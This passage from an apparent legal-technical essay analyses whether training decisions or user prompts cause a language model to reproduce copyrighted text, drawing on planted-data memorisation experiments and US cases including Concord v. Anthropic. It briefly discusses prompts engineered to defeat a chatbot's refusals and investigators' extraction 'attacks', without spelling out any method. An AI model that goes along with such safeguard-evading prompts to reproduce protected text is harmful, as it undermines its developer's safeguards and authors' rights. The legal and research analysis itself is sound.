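Pythia's developers created its random test set to measure performance, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately hold out random samples whenever they make a decision that might affect memorisation. For example, Meta gave extra emphasis to selected high-quality text near the end of training Llama 3. If it had held out a random part of that text, an expert could now estimate how the extra emphasis affected memorisation of the rest.

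A developer who plants texts in the training data can choose how often each one appears. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) took excerpts from Project Gutenberg books and used a model trained only on web text to filter out duplicates and excerpts it had already memorised. It divided the rest into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced for how predictable the excerpts were, and repeated the excerpts between 1 and 128 times depending on the group. This kind of experiment can compare the effects of three exposures and one, which is not possible with the Pile's test set.

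Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that researchers can plant texts in training data without damaging the model. They ran ten experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing 1.8% of its data. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a version trained without the changes. In one experiment, they planted answers to test questions. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19.

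The researchers also tested whether the experiments interfered with one another. They took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment, and checked whether the results of the others changed. They found no sign of interference, but this test was unsuitable for their experiment on exact copying, the one most relevant to copyright.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers routinely plant texts in training data to address the inflated results models get on tests whose questions they trained on. A developer would insert some test questions a known number of times, hold others back, and use both to calibrate a score that estimates whether the model has trained on any other question. They tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without planted test questions.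 Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the simplest scores, and examples from Wikipedia could often calibrate scores for other kinds of text.

The scores were almost useless for questions that appeared once in the training data. They distinguished a planted question from a held-out one between 52% and 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For questions repeated 64 or 256 times, the figure was at least 98%. In any case, the score estimates whether a text was in the training data, and the developer in the invented example admits that the novel was.

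A better design for copyright would use passages from unpublished fiction, with the authors' permission. The developer could randomly assign each passage to appear in a book file, in a set of web-style quotations, in both or in neither. One training run would then produce all four rates from the overdetermination example, averaged over hundreds of passages instead of dozens of models. The developer could also vary the number of quotations and passes. However, the developer would have to set this up before training, and might not want to create evidence that could help plaintiffs.

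### General and specific causation

US courts already distinguish group evidence from individual evidence in toxic torts. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that general causation means a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation means it caused the disease in a particular person. A plaintiff must prove both. *Causality and Association* (2007) adds that the proof of general causation must apply at the plaintiff's level of exposure. By analogy, evidence that models memorise texts repeated 256 times would not be enough to prove general causation for a novel that appeared three times in the training data.

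Evidence of general causation could be much better for AI models than for chemicals. Outside drug trials, epidemiologists usually have to rely on observing people, because deliberately exposing them to a suspected poison would be unethical, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) notes. But a developer can insert harmless texts into the training data at random and measure how each level of exposure affects memorisation.

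The document-level Pythia study and the work by Lesci and colleagues both concern general causation. Lesci and colleagues state that their causal claims apply only to groups of texts that the model trained on at the same time. The simulated removal of datasets does not establish even general causation because it lacks random assignment.

Neither randomised study can prove or disprove that training on one particular novel made a model memorise it. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical drug lawsuit, the plaintiff objects that a trial measures the drug's effect on all patients, not on patients like the man who died. An author could make the same objection to the Pythia averages, and it would be a strong objection because models memorise some books more than others.

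Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) make a similar point in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, using an imaginary trial in which 30% of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. If a woman took aspirin and recovered within half an hour, the probability that she needed the aspirin to recover in that time is between 60% and 100%, and even that range assumes she is comparable to the patients in the trial.

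Planted texts can make this range very narrow. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 unpublished pages three times each and holds out another 1,000. The finished model completes 20 of the planted pages and none of the held-out pages. Planting raised the completion rate by only two percentage points, but if it had no effect, the chance that all 20 completed pages would be planted ones is about one in a million. For a planted page that the model completes, the planting was almost certainly necessary. Even if the true completion rate for held-out pages were 0.3%, about the highest plausible rate given none in 1,000, the probability that the planting was necessary would be at least 85%.

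This would be good evidence of specific causation for an obscure page of the novel. It would be much weaker for the disputed passage, because readers have quoted that passage online, unlike the planted pages. In the first version of the invented example, 30% of models trained without the file reproduce the passage, so a rate close to zero for unpublished pages is the wrong comparison. The developer would need planted passages that had been quoted online about as often as the disputed one, and an expert would still have to argue that the passages were alike in everything else that affects memorisation.

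Specific causation concerns one passage in one model, but a comparison within the disputed model's training run averages over many texts, and retraining to test the disputed passage averages over many models, so both leave some uncertainty. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by holding out a few random chapters of every book. If the model could complete many pages from the novel's included chapters and none from its held-out chapters, that would be strong evidence that the file had caused this model to memorise the novel, though a much-quoted passage would still need separate proof.

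## Whether a training decision caused the memorisation

A developer can delete a book file and train again, but every training run must have some number of passes over the data, some learning rate and some model size. To apply the but-for test to one of these hyperparameters, a court has to compare the value the developer chose with an alternative that somebody must specify.

### Choosing the alternative

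Suppose nobody has quoted a particular passage from the novel online, so the model can learn it only from the book file. With a large model and three passes over the books, 80% of training runs produce a model that completes the passage, compared with 55% for two passes and 10% for one.

The result for the same model depends on which alternative it is compared with. If the alternative is one pass, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least 87.5% that the extra passes were necessary for memorisation, so the novelist should win on factual causation. If it is two passes, the probability is between 31% and 56%, and the novelist may well lose. If it is ten passes, the developer can say that its choice made memorisation less likely.

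In negligence cases, the but-for test usually compares the defendant's conduct with reasonable care. The jury in *Doull*, for example, compared what the nurse practitioner did with what a careful one would have done. Copyright infringement does not require carelessness, so copyright law has no ready-made standard of how a careful developer would act.

Product liability is a closer model. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on the subject, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Someone burned when a car's fuel tank ruptured would normally have to propose a safer tank and show that it would have prevented or reduced the burns. The alternative must also be practical, so a car limited to walking pace would not qualify, even though it would be safer.

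A much smaller language model would memorise less of the novel, but it would also be worse at most other things. Training on the books only once might reduce the model's quality only slightly, and removing duplicates might not reduce it at all. So the decision with the largest effect on memorisation may not be the one for which the developer had a reasonable alternative.

The alternative could also be whatever the developer would actually have done, as in the patent case *Grain Processing*. This comparison is sensible for damages, but it favours a developer whose second choice was at least as bad. If the developer would otherwise have made four passes, its decision to make three caused no extra memorisation.

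### Failing to remove duplicates

The novelist might instead complain about an omission, such as the developer's failure to remove duplicate copies of the book. An omission can pass the but-for test if the missing act would have prevented the harm. But countless omissions pass that test for any harm, so courts usually narrow them down by asking who had a duty to act. US copyright law imposes no general duty to deduplicate training data.

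The novelist can avoid this difficulty by describing the same conduct as an act, since the developer trained on all the copies, but this changes the comparison. If the corpus contained 50 copies of the file, the omission claim compares training on 50 copies with training on one, while the claim about unauthorised training compares 50 with none. If one copy would have been enough for the model to memorise the passage, only the claim about unauthorised training succeeds.

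Researchers have known for years that duplicates in training data increase memorisation. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that deduplication made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. The same year, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a sequence that appeared once. Those models were small by current standards, but the findings helped make deduplication normal practice.

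Deduplication is a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative because it is cheap and can improve the model. But the novelist would still have to specify a filter, since removing only exact copies leaves near-copies in the data.

### The Hubble experiments

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested several training decisions under controlled conditions. Its eight main models covered every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. The standard models were trained on filtered web pages, and the perturbed models on nearly the same pages with extra texts inserted.

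The inserted texts included 1,000-character excerpts from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

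One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a held-out one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The table covers excerpts from little-read books and models trained on 500 billion tokens. The standard model in the last row was never trained on any of the passages, so its scores show how much the groups differ by chance.

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
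|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, perturbed | 53.9% | 55.6% | 73.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 billion weights, perturbed | 52.0% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 8 billion weights, standard | 52.2% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 54.5% |

A single copy made almost no detectable difference, while 64 copies made the larger model's passages almost perfectly distinguishable. Model size mattered too, since the larger model reached about the same score with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. These scores can reflect memorisation that is much too weak for a model to complete a passage.

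The amount of other text also mattered. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model memorised less on nearly every task when trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei, Godbole and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it. The longer run also spread the copies over about five times as many updates, so the drop in memorisation could come from the wider spacing, the passages' smaller share of the corpus, or both.

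Dilution would be a strange alternative design in a copyright case, because the developer would protect the novelist by collecting five times as much text, much of it belonging to other authors.

To test the effect of order, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Two received the inserted texts in only one half of training, and four in only one quarter. When the texts came in the first quarter, the finished model did not memorise them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had received them throughout. During training, memorisation of texts inserted 256 times rose as the copies arrived, then faded once they stopped.

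Moving the novel to the start of training would burden the developer very little, which makes it a more plausible alternative than dilution. But some text has to come last, and if it belongs to another author, the developer has only shifted the risk of memorisation to that author's work. Putting public-domain or licensed text at the end would avoid this. Developers may have a reason to keep the novel late in training, however, since Meta emphasised high-quality text near the end of training Llama 3. The Hubble researchers did not repeat the timing experiment with the 8-billion-weight model, and some of the sequences that Eichin and colleagues studied in Pythia stayed memorised through long stretches of later training.

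Two smaller results suggest that size and fame don't fully explain memorisation. Among models with about the same number of weights, those with more layers memorised slightly more. The smaller model memorised excerpts from popular books no more easily than excerpts from little-read ones, and the larger model did so only slightly more easily. Since the researchers had removed web pages that repeated long stretches of the excerpts, fame may matter mainly because people copy a famous book's words. That could help explain why Llama memorised so much more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*.

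The novelist might also argue that the developer should have removed the passage after training. Hubble tested three unlearning methods on half of the texts that had been inserted 256 times. None removed those texts without also damaging the model's performance on the other half and on unseen texts. The developer could therefore show that removing the passage with these methods would also harm the model's performance on other texts.

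### How the choice of metric changes the result

Wei, Godbole and colleagues warn that whether a model counts as having memorised a text depends on the metric. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the model's loss on that passage by a statistically significant amount. But when the researchers gave the model fifty tokens of the passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly, a difference appeared only at sixteen copies.

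The novelist's expert could therefore report that four copies increased memorisation, and the developer's expert that they did not, and both would be describing the same model accurately. Completion is the more relevant measure for a claim about a copied passage, but a long copy with one wrong word counts as a failure under exact completion. The researchers conclude that numerical measures are unlikely to settle copyright debates by themselves.

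There are other reasons to treat the Hubble results with caution. The researchers trained each main combination of settings only once, so some of the differences between model sizes or corpus sizes could come from the random seed, although the pattern was similar across many kinds of text. The inserted excerpts were also much shorter than a book. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble run used.

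### Passes, learning rate and training objective

Copies scattered through a corpus are similar enough to repeated passes over a collection of books to be informative, although passes space the repetitions more evenly. In the table of Hubble scores, going from one copy to four made little difference. At that scale, three passes over an otherwise unrepeated novel would probably not make a model memorise an average page. Larger models need fewer repetitions, so a jump from 10% to 80% is possible, but a novelist would need evidence from a comparable model.

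There is less evidence on the learning rate. All the Hubble models used the same maximum learning rate, and the rate fell to a tenth of that maximum by the end of training. Each update therefore changed the weights least in the last quarter of training, yet the models retained the texts from that quarter best. This suggests that recency can outweigh a higher learning rate, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a different learning rate throughout training. An expert would need to run new experiments to show that the learning rate caused the memorisation.

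The training objective is the formula for the loss that training tries to lower. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed it while keeping the learning rate and the number of updates fixed:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

To calculate the sharpened loss, the software divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities. This exaggerates the differences between the scores and pushes the model towards very confident predictions. Training is ordinary when α is 0 and uses only the sharpened loss when α is 1.

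They took 1,000 questions from each of five standard tests, added 50 of them to the training data with their answers, and held out the other 950. They then trained six kinds of model with different values of α. In all 30 combinations of model and test, accuracy on the added questions rose with α. The fitted increase between α = 0 and α = 1 ranged from about 3 to 38 percentage points, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. The increase averaged about 21 points in the largest model and 10 in the smallest.

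The smallest increases are only one or two questions out of 50, though it would be surprising for all 30 to go in the same direction by chance. One supporting measurement is harder to accept. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the gap in perplexity between unseen and seen texts shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α rose. Zhang and Emami interpret this as stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen texts should have widened the gap.

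They also measured the loss on ordinary sequences from the training corpus. For rare sequences, it fell from 36.8 to 29.7 when α rose from 0 to 0.8. If these are totals in nats, the change of objective made the sequences about a thousand times as likely, but their typical probability was still below one in a trillion, so the model was not close to regurgitating them.

This evidence is useful against a developer that chose a sharpened objective, because ordinary training would be the obvious alternative. It is of little use against a developer that trained in the ordinary way, because the experiment did not include a setting designed to produce less memorisation than ordinary training.

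### When two decisions work together

Training decisions can also depend on one another. Suppose the developer trains many models of two sizes and finds these rates for the unquoted passage:

| | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 5% |
| Large model | 10% | 80% |

The developer chose the large model and three passes. Making only one pass would have cut the rate by 70 percentage points, and choosing the small model would have cut it by 75. These reductions add up to 145 points, although the highest rate in the table is only 79 points above the lowest.

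Here, memorisation usually required both decisions, so each was a but-for cause. The probability that the decision was necessary is at least 87.5% for the extra training passes and at least 94% for the larger model. This is the reverse of the overdetermined case, in which neither the book file nor the 300 quotations was a but-for cause because each was enough by itself. A harm can legally have several but-for causes, as with the drunk driver in *Holmgren*.

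Measuring the four rates would take a lot of computing time. Wei, Godbole and colleagues used 1,130 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one specialised chip) to train a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 for one with 8 billion weights. Twenty runs for each cell of the table at those sizes would take about 350,000 GPU-hours, compared with 200,000 for the whole Hubble project.

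The Shapley value gives the two changes shares that add up to their combined effect of 79 points, by averaging what each change adds over the two possible orders. The extra passes add 4 points if they come first and 70 if they come second, so their share is 37. The larger model adds 9 points if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, so its share is 42.

These shares are a convention for dividing the result, not a measurement of how much each decision caused. The passes alone add 4 points and the size alone adds 9, which leaves 66 points that appear only when the developer does both. The Shapley value assigns half of the 66 to each decision because it treats them symmetrically, but no experiment could show that half of the joint effect belongs to the passes. Dividing the 79 points in proportion to the separate effects would give about 24 to the passes and 55 to the size, and would be just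 as consistent with the data.

The shares also depend on which alternative the model in court is compared with. Suppose a medium-sized model completes the passage in 6% of runs after one pass and 60% after three. If the medium model replaces the small one as the alternative, the passes account for 62 points and the size for 12, even though the model in court has not changed.

Adding another cause changes the shares again. Suppose the comparison with the small model also counts the book file as a cause, and no model completes the passage without that file. The shares are then 24 points for the passes, 26.5 for model size and 29.5 for the file. The share for the passes falls by 13 points, although their effect on training has not changed.

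A court would rarely need these shares to decide liability when one developer made both decisions. They could be useful if one company built the large model, another made the extra passes over the book, and a court had to divide the damages between them. The court should then adopt the Shapley value because the division seems fair, just as it might adopt an equal split for that reason.

### The fair-learning standard

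Wei and colleagues, whose Pythia analyses found little effect from upweighting single documents, propose a legal standard for training decisions called fair learning, which they define as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". They draw partly on the law on defective designs and on people who materially contribute to someone else's infringement. Courts would decide in each case how much memorisation is substantial, and could set the threshold to favour either developers or copyright owners. Technical guidelines might later make the standard more like a fixed rule, although Wei and colleagues worry that dominant companies could shape the guidelines to suit themselves.

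One example Wei and colleagues give is the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. They say the newspaper alleges that the companies gave its articles extra weight in training. They argue that this could matter to the third fair use factor, the amount and importance of what the defendant used, because extra weight increases the risk of memorisation.

If the allegation is true, it suggests that somebody thought the articles were especially valuable, but it does not show that the extra weight made a model memorise any of them. The effect would probably depend on how many copies the dataset already contained. Tripling the weight of an article that appears once is equivalent to going from one copy to three, which made little difference at Hubble's scale. For an article that appears 20 times, it is equivalent to going from 20 copies to 60. In the larger Hubble model, going from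 16 copies to 64 raised the detection score from 73% to almost 100%. The extra weight could therefore make little difference for most articles but determine whether a model memorises one that was widely copied.

A bigger problem is that "substantially increase" needs a baseline. Comparing with a model that never trained on the novel mostly repeats the question of whether training caused memorisation, while comparing with a different way of training on it means the court needs the stated alternative again. Three passes instead of one add 4 points in the small model and 70 in the large one, so a court can't judge whether training was fair from the number of passes alone.

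The result also depends on whether a court examines decisions one at a time. The definition refers to a training regime, but Wei and colleagues apply it by checking whether any training decision substantially affected memorisation. Suppose a developer makes three passes over the books and also leaves 50 copies of the novel in the training data, and either decision alone would be enough for memorisation. Reversing only one of them would leave memorisation almost unchanged, so each decision passes the test even though the regime as a whole fails it. The standard would work better if courts compared the whole regime with a complete, practical alternative.

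The definition also leaves open whether to measure memorisation for each work or as an average across works. An average can hide a few heavily memorised books, so a novelist who wrote one of them will want a test for individual works, while a developer will prefer the average. The choice of metric is open too, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics capture facts and common phrases as well as protected expression.

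Existing law gives the proposal only partial support. Wei and colleagues rely on cases in which a technology's design affected the fair use analysis. In *Field v. Google*, the court excused Google's stored copies of web pages partly because Google followed the industry's method for letting website owners opt out. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, Google benefited from displaying small, low-resolution pictures in its image search. However, neither case involved a machine-learning model that had memorised its training data.

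The proposal also relies on *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), in which the Supreme Court treated the propriety of the defendant's conduct as relevant to fair use. That support weakened in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), when the Court said it was justified to doubt whether bad faith has any role in fair use.

The recent AI rulings fit the fair-learning standard only loosely. In *Kadrey*, the model's inability to reproduce the plaintiffs' books helped Meta. But in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found the training fair even though he assumed that the models had memorised the books. Under the standard, that assumption could have counted heavily against Anthropic.

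A court could still use evidence about training decisions within the existing factors, for instance to decide how much of a book the developer used or whether the model's outputs could replace it. Adopting fair learning as a separate test would change the law. Even then, careful training would not automatically excuse a word-for-word copy in the output.

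## Proximate cause: developer, user or training choice

Even a perfect set of retraining experiments would leave a court with too many causes. In the invented example, the book file, the three passes, the large model and the user's prompt could all pass the but-for test. Minor choices such as the seed or the batch size (the number of texts the software processes before each update) could pass it too.

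Proximate cause rules out most but-for causes. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree blew over onto a tram that was exceeding the speed limit. The driver's speed was a but-for cause of the accident, because at a lawful speed the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But the Pennsylvania Supreme Court did not let the town responsible for the tree blame the driver, because speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a tram.

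Like the tram's speed, the choice of seed did not raise the risk, because before training every seed had the same 80% chance of producing a model that completes the passage. But in the version where nobody had quoted the passage online, making three passes instead of one raised that chance from 10% to 80%. Experiments can therefore separate the decisions that raised the risk from those that only mattered in one run. They are less help in choosing between developer and user, because the copy needed both the training and the prompt.

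### Volition as a test of causation

US courts mostly make that choice through the volitional conduct requirement. It comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which an internet company's computers had automatically copied infringing material that a user posted. A federal trial court in California refused to hold the company directly liable. The judge reasoned that copyright infringement did not require fault but should still require "some element of volition or causation". He did not explain whether those were two requirements or one.

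In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), employees of a property-listing website looked at each photograph that users submitted and clicked a button to publish it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that the users, not the website, had caused the copying. It also noted that the screening reduced infringing material on the site.

Among the older cases, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) most closely resembles a dispute over a chatbot. The cable company Cablevision let subscribers record television programmes on its central servers instead of a box at home. Cablevision had designed the system, owned the servers and chosen the channels, but the Second Circuit held that the subscriber who pressed the record button made the copy. The court said that choosing the channels was not "sufficiently proximate" to the copying to make Cablevision the copier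 instead. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even if someone else made it.

In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), a case about a company that stored messages posted to online discussion groups, the Ninth Circuit settled for its own region that volition means causation, not an act of will. The court quoted a treatise that traces it to the proximate cause required for other torts.

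Two senior judges of the Second Circuit disagreed in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019) about whether volition means causation. Judge Jon Newman thought that it was best understood that way and that courts should call it causation. Judge John Walker, who had written *Cartoon Network*, thought the two concepts were different. He did not want to import the "confusing baggage" of proximate cause into copyright, where negligence is rarely at issue, and he argued that a three-judge panel had no power to make the change.

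Three years later, the Second Circuit decided *ABKCO v. Sagan* without mentioning this debate. William Sagan had bought a collection of unlicensed concert recordings, chosen which to sell online, and told his chief technology officer to digitise them. The court held that Sagan was not directly liable because there was no evidence that he "actually presse[d] the button". The First Circuit had reached the opposite result in 2012, in a case about an archbishop who told a colleague to post infringing texts on a website.

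Clarida thinks that *ABKCO* turned a description of one recording system into a bad general rule. Tort law allows several people to be liable for the same harm, but a test based on who pressed the button assumes that only one person matters. He agrees with Judge Newman that volition means proximate cause. In reply to Judge Walker's point about negligence, he notes that even the owner of a dangerous animal, who is liable without fault, must have caused the injury. On this view, building an automated system is a but-for cause of the copies its users make, but the users' independent acts usually break the causal chain.

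Clarida has the better argument about the law, since a test that excuses the man who ordered the copying is hard to defend. But Judge Walker has a practical point. Even Clarida quotes a scholar who called proximate cause the joker in a game of poker, because it can mean whatever a court needs it to mean. Before releasing a model, a developer could learn little from a proximate-cause test about whether it will be liable for the outputs.

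Clarida's usual result, that the user is the intervening cause, also fits language models imperfectly. In *Netcom* and *CoStar*, the users supplied the infringing works. Cablevision's subscribers did not, but each received a recording of a programme they had chosen. With a language model, the developer supplies the works during training, and a user may receive a passage from one without having asked for it.

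### Cox v. Sony and the pressure on direct liability

Until recently, even if a court decided that the user made the copy, the copyright owner could still sue the company for secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's infringement. Appeals courts applied one form, contributory liability, to a company that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Another form, vicarious liability, applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement.

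The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026. Music companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider, because its customers shared pirated songs. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court unanimously found Cox not liable. Seven justices also seem to have rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. The other two would have kept that test but applied it more narrowly. The Court did not rule on vicarious liability.

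The decision makes it more important who counts as the direct infringer. If only the user does, the author may be left with a claim against a stranger who typed one prompt. The copyright blog Copyhype quotes the law professor Guy Rub and the lawyer Aaron Moss, who both expect plaintiffs to rely more on direct liability, with the volitional conduct requirement as the main obstacle. In his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia defended that requirement as a way to direct claims to the right kind of liability, not to excuse defendants. Copyhype argues that courts should therefore reconsider it now that the alternative to direct liability is weaker.

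That argument has some force, but it does not change who caused a copy. A court that held developers directly liable only because *Cox* had ruled out another basis for liability would be getting around the Supreme Court's decision. The better reason to reconsider the volition requirement is that the older cases involved systems that copied what somebody else supplied.

### Concord v. Anthropic

A California lawsuit may produce one of the first US rulings on whether a chatbot's developer or its user causes an infringing output. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs, which Claude reproduced when the publishers' investigators asked for them.

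Anthropic (2024) opposed an early request for an injunction by arguing that the publishers had made these copies themselves. It said that they had typed the prompts and that there was no evidence anyone else had received the lyrics. The company compared itself to Cablevision, whose customers chose what to record. It argued that an earlier case, in which a broadcaster stored complete programmes and sent them out on demand, was different because Claude holds statistical correlations and produces lyrics unreliably. The publishers' expert had described the prompts as "attacks" and conceded that consistent results were unlikely.

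Judge Eumi Lee's early rulings left the issue open. In March 2025 she dismissed a claim of contributory liability because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) notes that she did not decide whether prompts by the publishers' own investigators could count as infringement by a third party. In October 2025 she allowed an amended claim to proceed. The publishers now alleged that Anthropic's guardrails, the software meant to stop Claude from giving out lyrics, had detected users' requests for lyrics and notified the company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

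The publishers asked for judgment without a trial in March 2026. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Claude reproduced lyrics because of its training, and that Anthropic trained it on lyrics so that it could answer requests for them. The motion reports that direct requests produced exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs now in the case, and that dozens of indirect requests produced further copies. On volition, the publishers rely on Ninth Circuit decisions that consider who selected the material and who started the copying. They add that holding users responsible would punish them for copies they had not requested and could not control.

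Anthropic replied in April that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' agents had prompted many of the outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the publishers had dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night before. This was less than a month after *Cox*, though the timing does not prove that *Cox* was the reason. Without them, the claim over outputs now depends on direct liability, and therefore on volition.

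In August the publishers argued that Anthropic's guardrails show it controls Claude's output and therefore acts with volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). This is one of their weaker arguments. LoopNet's employees looked at every photograph and still did not cause the copying, partly because screening reduced infringement. Treating safeguards as proof of responsibility would also give developers a reason to remove them.

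The argument about selection is stronger, but Anthropic also has a reply to it. It says that the lyrics entered the training data in web text along with billions of other works, and that Cablevision chose its channels more deliberately. A Cablevision subscriber, however, chose a particular programme to record. Someone who asks Claude for the lyrics of a named song makes a similar choice, but someone who asks for a new song and receives an old one has not chosen to copy anything. In the second case, it makes little sense to call the user the copier, and Anthropic is the only plausible candidate.

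The investigators' success with all 499 songs is also weaker evidence than it seems that Claude produced lyrics easily. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working and they made fifty attempts per song, they would have expected at least one copy for about 496 songs. Anthropic complained in 2024 that the publishers had not disclosed their failed attempts. The court would need the full log of prompts, including failures, to judge how much work the investigators had to do.

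Judge Lee heard the motions in October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her on 21 October as open to the fair use defense and unsure how to divide the case. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Those categories also matter for causation, because a requested lyric and an unrequested one may have different legal causes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* (2026) lists no opinion yet.

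The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs and Anthropic's alleged downloading from pirate libraries. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the claim over outputs because the complaint gave no example of one. Anthropic did not seek to dismiss the claims about downloading and training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that he could not be directly liable for downloads that the complaint attributed to others, much as Sagan had argued in *ABKCO*. On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissal does not decide who caused the outputs in the first suit.

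### Prompts as intervening acts

OpenAI similarly argues that the New York Times manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. If true, this weakens the claim that ordinary readers were getting articles from ChatGPT for free, but it does not explain where the rest of each article came from.

Measuring how much a prompt contributed takes far less computation than measuring how much the training data did. The weights are already fixed, so an expert can test another prompt in seconds. But the expert needs the version of the model that produced the output, with the safeguards it had at the time. Anthropic added new safeguards after the publishers sued, so testing Claude today would not show how it responded in 2023.

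The expert should also give each prompt to a model that never trained on any copy of the novel. Suppose that repeated attempts with both models produce the passage at these invented rates:

| User's prompt | Model trained on the novel | Model never trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the passage by the novel's title | 2%, usually refused | 0% |
| Types the fifty tokens before the passage | 90% | 0% |
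| Asks for the passage with a trick that defeats the refusal | 60% | 0% |
| Pastes in the passage and asks for it back | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the user supplied the copy, and the developer should not be liable for it. In the other three rows, the author's words came from training. The prompt strongly affected whether they appeared but did not contain them. The Munich court used much the same reasoning when it held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics.

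These figures do not show whether the user's act breaks the causal chain. Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third), an intervening act does not relieve the first actor of liability if the harm is one of the risks that made the first actor's conduct wrongful. A landlord who negligently leaves a building's front door unlocked can be liable for a burglary, although the burglar acted freely, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving the door unlocked negligent.

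A plain request is a weak intervening act in this sense, because chatbots are built to answer questions and the developer must expect people to ask for well-known texts. The main authority on the other side is *Cartoon Network*, since the person who names the novel has chosen what to copy. A court that follows it closely could hold the user responsible even for a one-line request. The Ninth Circuit's definition of volition as causation leaves more room to hold the developer liable, but Copyhype lists another Ninth Circuit decision, *Fox v. Dish*, among those in which courts asked who pressed the button.

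Typing fifty tokens from the novel takes more effort, and the user probably has the book open, but the effort does not make the act abnormal. A reader might type half a page to find out what comes next, and the developer trained the model to continue text. The need for a long prefix is a better argument about damages than about proximate cause, since a reader who already owns the book is less likely to use the output instead of buying it.

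Developers have their best case when a user designs a prompt to defeat the safeguards. The user knows that the developer does not want to provide the text, breaks the terms of service to get it, and could easily have done otherwise. The author can reply that the developer built the safeguards because it foresaw such prompts. That reply would be strong if the law required developers to keep memorised books from leaking, as it requires landlords to take reasonable care over locks. Copyright law imposes no such general duty, so a court could reasonably treat the user as the cause.

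Anthropic argues that publishers cannot infringe their own copyrights, so copies their agents make by prompting the model are not infringements. The publishers cite decisions that accept an investigator's purchases or viewings as proof of infringement. Even if Anthropic is right, the investigators' results are evidence of what other users could obtain with the same prompts. That evidence is much more relevant to ordinary users if the prompt was a request anyone might type than if it was an attack that took an expert weeks.

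### What a developer could have foreseen

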